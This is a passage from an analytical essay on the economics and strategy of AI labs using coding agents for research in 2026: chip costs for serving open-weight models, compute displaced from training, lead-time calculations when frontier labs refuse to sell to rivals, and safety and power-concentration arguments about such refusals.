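| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 256 on 12 chips | 84 | 36 |
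| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 48 on 16 chips | 528 | 176 |

vLLM puts the full cost of a GB300 at $2.31 an hour. The 528 chips for Kimi K3 would cost $10.7 million a year and the 84 for DeepSeek V4 Pro $1.7 million, including the nights when they stand idle.

Claude Opus 5 would cost about $11.20 per agent-hour for the same number of tokens as Kimi K3, or $35 million a year for the 500 researchers. vLLM advertises a 14.6-fold saving over Opus 5, but this assumes the chips are always busy. If the lab uses them only in office hours, the saving falls to about threefold, not counting the wages of the staff who run the system. Neither figure is adjusted for the quality of the models' work.

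These estimates could easily be several times too low. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. The average must then be at least

0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 a day.

At Opus 5 prices, 3.1 agent-workdays would cost only about $280. OpenAI's models may cost more per token, but if its agents instead process more text, the Kimi installation would need about 1,800 chips rather than 528. Older equipment would require more chips. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* recorded about half of vLLM's September throughput per chip, and its *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* recorded about two-fifths.

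Use is also growing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by what the researchers' tokens would cost at API prices. A lab whose use grew at that rate would outgrow a fixed number of chips within months.

Most companies use far less. Large companies pay about $13 a day per programmer for Claude Code (Rojas, 2026, *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*). At that rate, Claude Code for 500 people would cost $1.6 million a year, while 32 chips running Kimi K3 could do the same work for about $650,000. Paying a handful of engineers to look after the chips would use up most of the savings.

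At the other extreme, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, though some had left agents running for hours just to raise their totals. That averages about 23 million tokens per second. At vLLM's rate of 11,800 tokens per second per chip, about 2,000 GB300s running Kimi K3 could handle that load if it were steady and the text were as repetitive as in the test.

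### The training that those chips could have done

Every chip that serves an agent is one that the lab can't use for training or experiments. The usual estimate of the computing needed to pretrain a model is six operations per token for each parameter that the model uses on that token. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about

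6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a GB300 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during training, a little under half its rated speed, 528 of them could pretrain a model like Kimi K2 in about 65 days. Using those chips to serve Kimi K3 to 500 researchers for a year would therefore displace the pretraining of five or six such models. Serving DeepSeek V4 Pro on 84 chips for a year would displace slightly less than one.

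For a lab with 20,000 such chips, 528 is 2.6% of the total. Greenblatt's rough formula, in which progress depends on compute to the power 0.45, puts the loss of pace at about 1%. For a lab with 2,000 chips, it is 26% of the total, and the pace falls to

0.736^0.45 ≈ 0.87

of what it would have been. An agent that speeds up this lab's research by a factor of 1.3 would then give it only 1.3 × 0.87 ≈ 1.13. The lab might do better with the older DeepSeek model. Even if that gave a speed-up of only 1.25, it would take up so few chips that the lab would keep about 1.23.

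The lab suffers this loss only if it can't get more chips. If it can, the $35 million it no longer spends on Opus 5 would pay for about 1,700 of them, three times as many as Kimi needs. The loss therefore matters most for Chinese labs, which have trouble buying chips at any price and which Anthropic also refuses to serve.

### Renting the model from a host

A lab can also pay another company to run the model. The Korean summary *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for K3.1 Pro, which is 40% of Opus 5's prices. If Moonshot discounts repeated text as steeply as Anthropic does, the 500 researchers would cost about $14 million a year, compared with $10.7 million for chips that are idle at night. After paying staff, the lab would save little by running the model itself unless its agents also ran overnight, in which case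 the chips would cost only $3.6 million.

But renting can bring back the restrictions the lab wanted to escape. Databricks, an American data company that offers the Chinese Kimi models, forbids customers to use them or their output to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" anything that competes with Kimi. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation. A follower that builds general-purpose models would be in the same position as under Anthropic's competing-model clause.

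As a middle course, a lab can rent machines and install the model on them. The licence is then its only tie to the model's developer, but its code still sits on another company's computers, and that company could end the rental. SemiAnalysis lists B300 GPUs at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, depending on the type of cloud.

### What a lab can do with its own copy

Once a lab has Kimi K3's weights on its own chips, Moonshot can't switch the model off or watch how the lab uses it, and the licence has no expiry date. The lab's research code stays on its own systems, which matters a lot to a company such as Microsoft, whose lawyers worried about Fable 5's stored traffic. No classifier reroutes questions about pretraining, and the terms a US leader sets for its own service don't apply to a model the lab got elsewhere.

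The lab can also retrain the agent on its own code, past experiments and records of how its staff fixed faults. A leader's general-purpose agent has to read this material afresh in every session. Suppose the lab has a billion tokens of it and trains only a small set of extra parameters, one of the methods that Anthropic considered for weakening Fable 5. With 104 billion of Kimi K3's parameters active at a time, one pass takes at most about

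6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations,

or less than three hours on 64 chips at the speed assumed above. Even if a real run took ten times as long, it would be cheap. Preparing the data and finding out whether the training helped would probably take far longer.

Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to attempt many tasks, but the software for it is also free. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) presents Miles, a program for this kind of training that could train K3 from the day the model was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, shows how much further training can improve a model.

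Labs that develop open-weight models should find it easiest to do without the leaders' agents, since they can tune their own for their staff. Yet the researchers Lambert met at Chinese labs in the spring of 2026 were building with Claude, so having a capable model of their own was apparently not enough then. These visits came before Kimi K3's release and Alibaba's ban on Claude Code, so the preference may have weakened since.

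Keeping an agent current takes repeated work. Moonshot published K3's weights only 11 days after it began selling access to the model, and K3.1 Pro's after 12. But K3 had an unusual design, and the developers of both serving programs had to rewrite parts of their software for it. A lab that has retrained one model must also repeat the training and tests on the next. If it puts this off, its agent falls behind by more than those 11 or 12 days.

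### The price of a cut-off

In the illustrative year from the section on leads, the leader starts 6 months ahead and works at 1.5 times the old pace, while a follower with a bought agent works at 1.4 times. Now suppose that the leader refuses to sell and the follower's open-weight agent gives it a pace of 1.3. The follower does 15.6 months of work in the year, which leaves a lead in work of

6 + 18 − 15.6 = 8.4 months

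and a lead in time of 8.4 / 1.3 ≈ 6.5 months.

| The follower's agent | Pace | Lead in work after a year | Lead in time after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from the leader | 1.4 | 7.2 months | 5.1 months |
| Open-weight, with chips to spare | 1.3 | 8.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Open-weight, on a quarter of the lab's chips | 1.13 | 10.4 months | 9.2 months |
| None | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months |

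The refusal delays the follower by about 1.3 months. Without a substitute the delay would have been 6.9 months, so the open-weight agent prevents four-fifths of it. As with xAI, the follower loses only the bought agent's advantage over the open-weight one. The third row applies to the lab with 2,000 chips, where the shortage of chips does more harm than the weaker agent.

The result depends on the two agents being nearly as useful as each other. In the example at the end of the previous section, the best closed agent gave a speed-up of 3.3 and the open-weight one gave 1.54. If the leader also works at 3.3 times the old pace and sells the follower the closed agent, its lead stays at 6 months in work and falls to 1.8 months in time. If the leader refuses to sell, its lead after a year is about 27 months in work and 18 months in time. Refusing to sell would then greatly hold back the follower,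 even though the follower had a working substitute and had lost nothing it already owned.

### Whether new weights will keep coming

A downloaded model falls behind as newer ones come out. Suppose that in a second year the leader's pace rises to 2 while the follower's stays at 1.3 because developers have stopped publishing better weights. The follower would go from 6.5 months behind to about 13. If new weights raised its pace to 1.7, it would end the year only about 7 months behind.

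Some developers have already begun to withhold weights or tighten their licences. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6-Plus or, later, those of its flagship Qwen4-Max. Moonshot still publishes its best models, but on stricter terms. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name, while K3's also requires large sellers of model access to reach an agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected called the $20 million threshold for these sellers "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The condition may still help followers, because income from those platforms gives Moonshot a reason to keep publishing weights that a lab can use internally for free.

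Governments could also interrupt the supply of open weights. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Existing weights therefore look safe, but a future release might need a licence, which officials could delay or refuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after it appeared.

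An American follower also has to consider the risk of a US ban, which Interconnected warned about in July. If a ban came, the lab could turn to Amazon's Ergo or Mistral's Large 4. A careful lab would download each strong model as soon as it was released, even if it had no immediate plan to use it, since storing 1.56 terabytes costs very little.

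## Why leaders sell to rivals or refuse them

A leader that sells its agent to a follower earns money and helps the follower's research. For Anthropic, the money from a follower's researchers is now a small share of its revenue. Its stronger reasons to sell are that another leader would probably take the business and that several of its rivals supply its chips. People who care mainly about safety disagree about whether refusing makes AI less dangerous or just gives one company more power.

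### What a rival's business is worth

Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, it would earn about $68 billion a year. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) points out that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue a year to recoup its compute spending.

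A follower's research staff would contribute very little of this. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used at least $940 of tokens a day on average at API prices. If a follower's 1,000 researchers bought that much from Anthropic on 250 working days, they would spend

1,000 × $940 × 250 = $235 million a year,

or about 0.35% of Anthropic's revenue. The amount could grow quickly, though. A chart described by Willison (2026) shows daily spending per OpenAI researcher rising from about $160 in early July to about $600 in late August.

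A large company that builds models is a much more valuable customer than its researchers alone would be. Meta considered spending billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's tools, according to The News International's *Meta eyes major annual spending on Anthropic AI tools* (2026). The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* lists Meta and Microsoft among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers. Most of the two companies' programmers don't build AI models, so Anthropic has reason to keep selling to them while limiting help with model development, as it did with Fable 5.

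Anthropic can also bear the loss of a big customer more easily than it could a year ago. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The same spending would now make up 0.8% of revenue.

The sale would do little for Anthropic's own research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers' tokens and took in $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At about 15 cents per dollar of sales, the follower's $235 million would leave roughly $200 million. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research compute and infrastructure in those six months, so the extra money would increase that budget by about 1%. In Greenblatt's rough formula, its research would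 speed up by a factor of

1.01^0.45 ≈ 1.0045.

For a leader already working at 1.5 times the old pace, that adds about two and a half days of research a year. In the earlier example, buying an agent instead of using an open-weight one raised a follower's pace from 1.3 to 1.4 times the old pace, which added 1.2 months of research a year. If Anthropic cared only about its lead, and the follower could not buy a similar agent elsewhere, Anthropic should refuse to sell.

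### Scarce chips, suppliers and trust

Refusing costs even less when chips are scarce. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. This was a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. By turning away a rival, it could serve another customer or buy less of this expensive compute. Kaplan gave a similar reason for cutting off Windsurf.

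This will change if the long-term capacity arrives faster than demand grows. As Kahn explains, Anthropic must pay for much of that capacity whether or not customers use it. A chip that sat idle because Anthropic refused a rival would therefore cost the company almost as much as one in use.

Anthropic also depends on some of the companies it might refuse to sell to. It has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, all of which develop their own models. A dispute over access to Claude could make it harder for Anthropic to get chips from them later. No supplier is known to have made such a threat, but these commitments are far larger than any research team's bill for agents.

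Selling to rivals also helps a leader learn what AI researchers need, to the extent its contracts let it study their sessions. And a customer that relies on Claude has less reason to build its own agent. Cursor's staff began building a model after seeing Windsurf lose access, but Meta and Microsoft are trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude even though they can still buy it.

Refusing one customer can worry the others. Andrew Ng, founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, argues in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the restrictions of June 2026 pushed businesses and governments to seek AI that nobody else can switch off. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can leave with little or no notice. If a refusal drove away customers who provide 1% of its revenue, Anthropic would lose about $680 million a year, nearly three times what the 1,000 researchers would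 have paid.

There is little sign that this has happened. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But the main causes Mowshowitz gives are strong competition from OpenAI, dissatisfaction with several Opus models and concern about how Anthropic stores Fable traffic, not the limits on AI development.

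### Why one refusal does little

Now suppose that two leaders, A and B, sell equally good agents. Selling to a follower earns a profit of $200 million a year, which A and B split equally if both sell. Having an agent from either or both also makes the follower a stronger competitor, which costs A and B $150 million each a year in lost business. The table uses these illustrative figures to show each leader's net gain or loss in millions of dollars a year.

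| | B sells | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells** | A: −50, B: −50 | A: +50, B: −150 |
| **A refuses** | A: −150, B: +50 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B sells, A loses $50 million by selling and $150 million by refusing. If B refuses, A gains $50 million by selling and nothing by refusing. Whichever B chooses, A does better by selling, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sell and lose $50 million each, although they would have lost nothing if both had refused.

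The follower barely notices if only one of them refuses, because, like xAI, it can switch to a similar agent.

Leading labs compete for each other's customers. When OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor, Anthropic responded within hours by promising more capacity for Claude there. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that in June OpenAI was considering price cuts to win business customers from Anthropic. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

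Whether the leaders sell depends on how much the follower harms them. If that harm costs each leader less than $100 million, both are better off selling than if neither did. If it costs each more than $200 million, A still does best to sell if B sells, but does best to refuse if B refuses. Both might then refuse without a binding agreement, as long as each trusted the other to do so. A shortage of chips has a similar effect, because a seller with other customers waiting gains almost nothing from serving the follower.

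### What could make refusal work

A single clear leader would not have to worry about B. In the earlier example of a closed agent far better than any open-weight one, refusing to sell increased the leader's lead after a year from 1.8 months to 18 months. A $200 million profit would probably not make up for losing those extra months. The follower might offer far more, but a leader that hoped to automate all its research might not want to sell at any realistic price. This reasoning depends on the leader staying clearly ahead, though, and Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a lab can lose ground within months.

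Several leaders could instead follow a shared rule against selling to rivals. In the table, a penalty of more than $100 million would make refusal the better choice whatever the other leader did. The rule would need to cover every company with a similar agent, and inspectors would have to catch sales made through subsidiaries and resellers. The rule would also need a government's backing, because leaders that privately agreed to refuse a competitor could break antitrust law.

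Anthropic takes a similar position on slowing its own research. It supports a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). An open letter quoted by Willison (2026) calls for the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. These proposals concern research rather than sales, but in both cases a company that holds back alone may lose ground.

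A government order takes the decision about whether to sell away from the seller. The order of June 2026 kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government could go further and ban full automation of AI development. But if an order applies to only one company, that company's customers go to its competitors.

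A government could also force leaders to sell. It would then have to regulate the price and quality of access, since a leader could otherwise comply while charging an enormous price or offering only an old model.

### The safety case for refusing

In section 6.1 of its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic warns that its work may speed up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Even if Anthropic prevented its own models from causing serious harm, its work could help another lab build an equally powerful model sooner, with weaker safeguards.

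Anthropic lists several ways this could happen. Other labs can distil its models, learn from leaked information, or study Claude to work out how Anthropic improved it. Anthropic's success also attracts investment in AI, and its orders for compute encourage suppliers to build more. The list omits a rival's engineers using Claude to write training code, although Anthropic expected some other leading developers to use Opus 4.6. The limits on Fable 5 in June addressed this kind of help.

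Refusing to sell to rivals would not stop all of these effects. A follower with no Claude account can still raise money from investors who have seen Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's spending commitments may speed up the industry more than its sales to a few research teams do.

Faster progress could raise risk by leaving less time to study AI systems before they become dangerous, to improve safety measures and to write laws. But Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether acceleration increases risk overall, and a footnote gives three ways it might reduce it:

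- It could preserve democracies' lead in AI over authoritarian states.
- It could make it likelier that developers build very advanced AI with something like today's methods, which tend to avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals.
- Very advanced AI could arrive before computing hardware becomes extremely plentiful, when progress might be even faster and imbalances of power greater.

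The first of these supports refusing Chinese labs but selling to an American or British follower. The other two could support selling to almost anyone, because they concern how soon advanced AI arrives. Anthropic's list therefore doesn't justify refusing every competitor. The case for refusal is strongest when a follower has weak safeguards and could not easily get a similar agent elsewhere.

A longer lead might also give the leader time to be careful. Transformer mentions the suggestion that a leader far enough ahead could pause and spend its compute on safety research. In the earlier example of a follower that fell back on an open-weight agent, refusing to sell would have given the leader about six extra weeks to do this. But Anthropic has said it will not pause alone, so anyone who supports refusal for this reason has to trust the company to use a lead more cautiously than it has promised.

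### The case against concentrating power

Nathan Lambert objects that safety depends partly on people outside the leading labs understanding AI. He argues in Interconnects that a technology this powerful will not remain under one private company's control, and that governments will eventually want to either control it themselves or make it open. He considers an open ecosystem much safer.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects to letting a handful of companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems. He wants a well-funded research commons that can compete with those companies, rather than unconditional openness.

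Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if regulation restricted powerful models, only organisations rich enough to train them or willing to steal them would have them. He feared these groups could become more powerful than any state.

These arguments support access for independent researchers more directly than sales to rival labs. Anthropic could refuse xAI and still give university researchers full access to look for faults in its models. A rival provides a different kind of check, since it can offer customers another choice and keep one company from setting the terms for everyone.

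Selling access also leaves much of the power with the seller, which can withdraw that access. People who fear concentrated power therefore have more reason to support open-weight models than to ask leaders to sell more freely. The risk is that labs with poor safeguards could use the same weights.

### Howard's proposal

In a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard proposed reversing Anthropic's policy. The lab with the top-ranked model would not be allowed to use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that the rule would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard added that people should not try to slow AI's self-improvement, but the point of the proposal was that a lab that wants a slowdown should begin with itself.

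The frontier would still advance under this rule, because the leader would keep its staff, its chips and its older models. Suppose the newest agent gives a pace of 3.3 and the one before it gives 1.6. A leader 6 months ahead in work would have to use the older agent, while a follower could use the newer one. The follower would catch up after

6 / (3.3 − 1.6) ≈ 3.5 months.

During that time, the frontier would move about half as fast as it otherwise would. Once the follower built a better model, it would become the leader and could not use that model for its own research. But it could keep using the old leader's model, which would no longer be top-ranked, and the frontier would again move at a pace of at least 3.3.

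If the newest agent gave a pace of only 1.5 and the older one 1.4, the rule would slow the leader by about 7%, and the follower would need five years to catch up. Either way, the rule does more to limit a large lead than to stop progress.

It would also give labs a reason to avoid the top rank. A leader could keep its best model unreleased, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and let only its own researchers use it. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test unreleased models and check what staff used them for. They would have the same difficulty as Fable 5's classifier, because much of the work of building a model looks like ordinary programming.

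Anthropic's safety concern also remains, because Howard's rule would give the best agent to labs with weaker safeguards. But the proposal is still a reasonable criticism of Anthropic, because the company limits Fable 5's help with other labs' model development while using its own best models for the same work. If the pace of AI is dangerous in itself, Anthropic's own research adds to that danger.

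### One leader or several

The safety case for refusing to sell to rivals assumes that one careful lab with a long lead is safer than several close competitors, because competitors may cut corners to keep up. Lambert, Konwinski and Howard worry more about one organisation having too much power and too little outside scrutiny. Howard's proposal assumes that keeping labs close in capability is safer, even if more of them can then do advanced research.

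A simple calculation shows what they would have to disagree about. Suppose that a single leading lab has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. If three similar labs each had the same chance, independently of one another, the total risk would be

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If a single lab's risk were 5%, three labs would be safer only if competition and outside scrutiny reduced each one's risk to below about 1.7%. If the single lab were dominant and also had a 5% chance of abusing its power, its total risk would be nearly 10%, and three labs would be safer if each one's risk were below about 3.4%. If racing made each of the three more careless, the single lab would be safer again.

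Nobody has reliable values for these risks, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's refusal to pause unilaterally suggests that close competitors make it harder for a cautious lab to slow down. But users who could switch to a competitor got Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden limits visible within two days.
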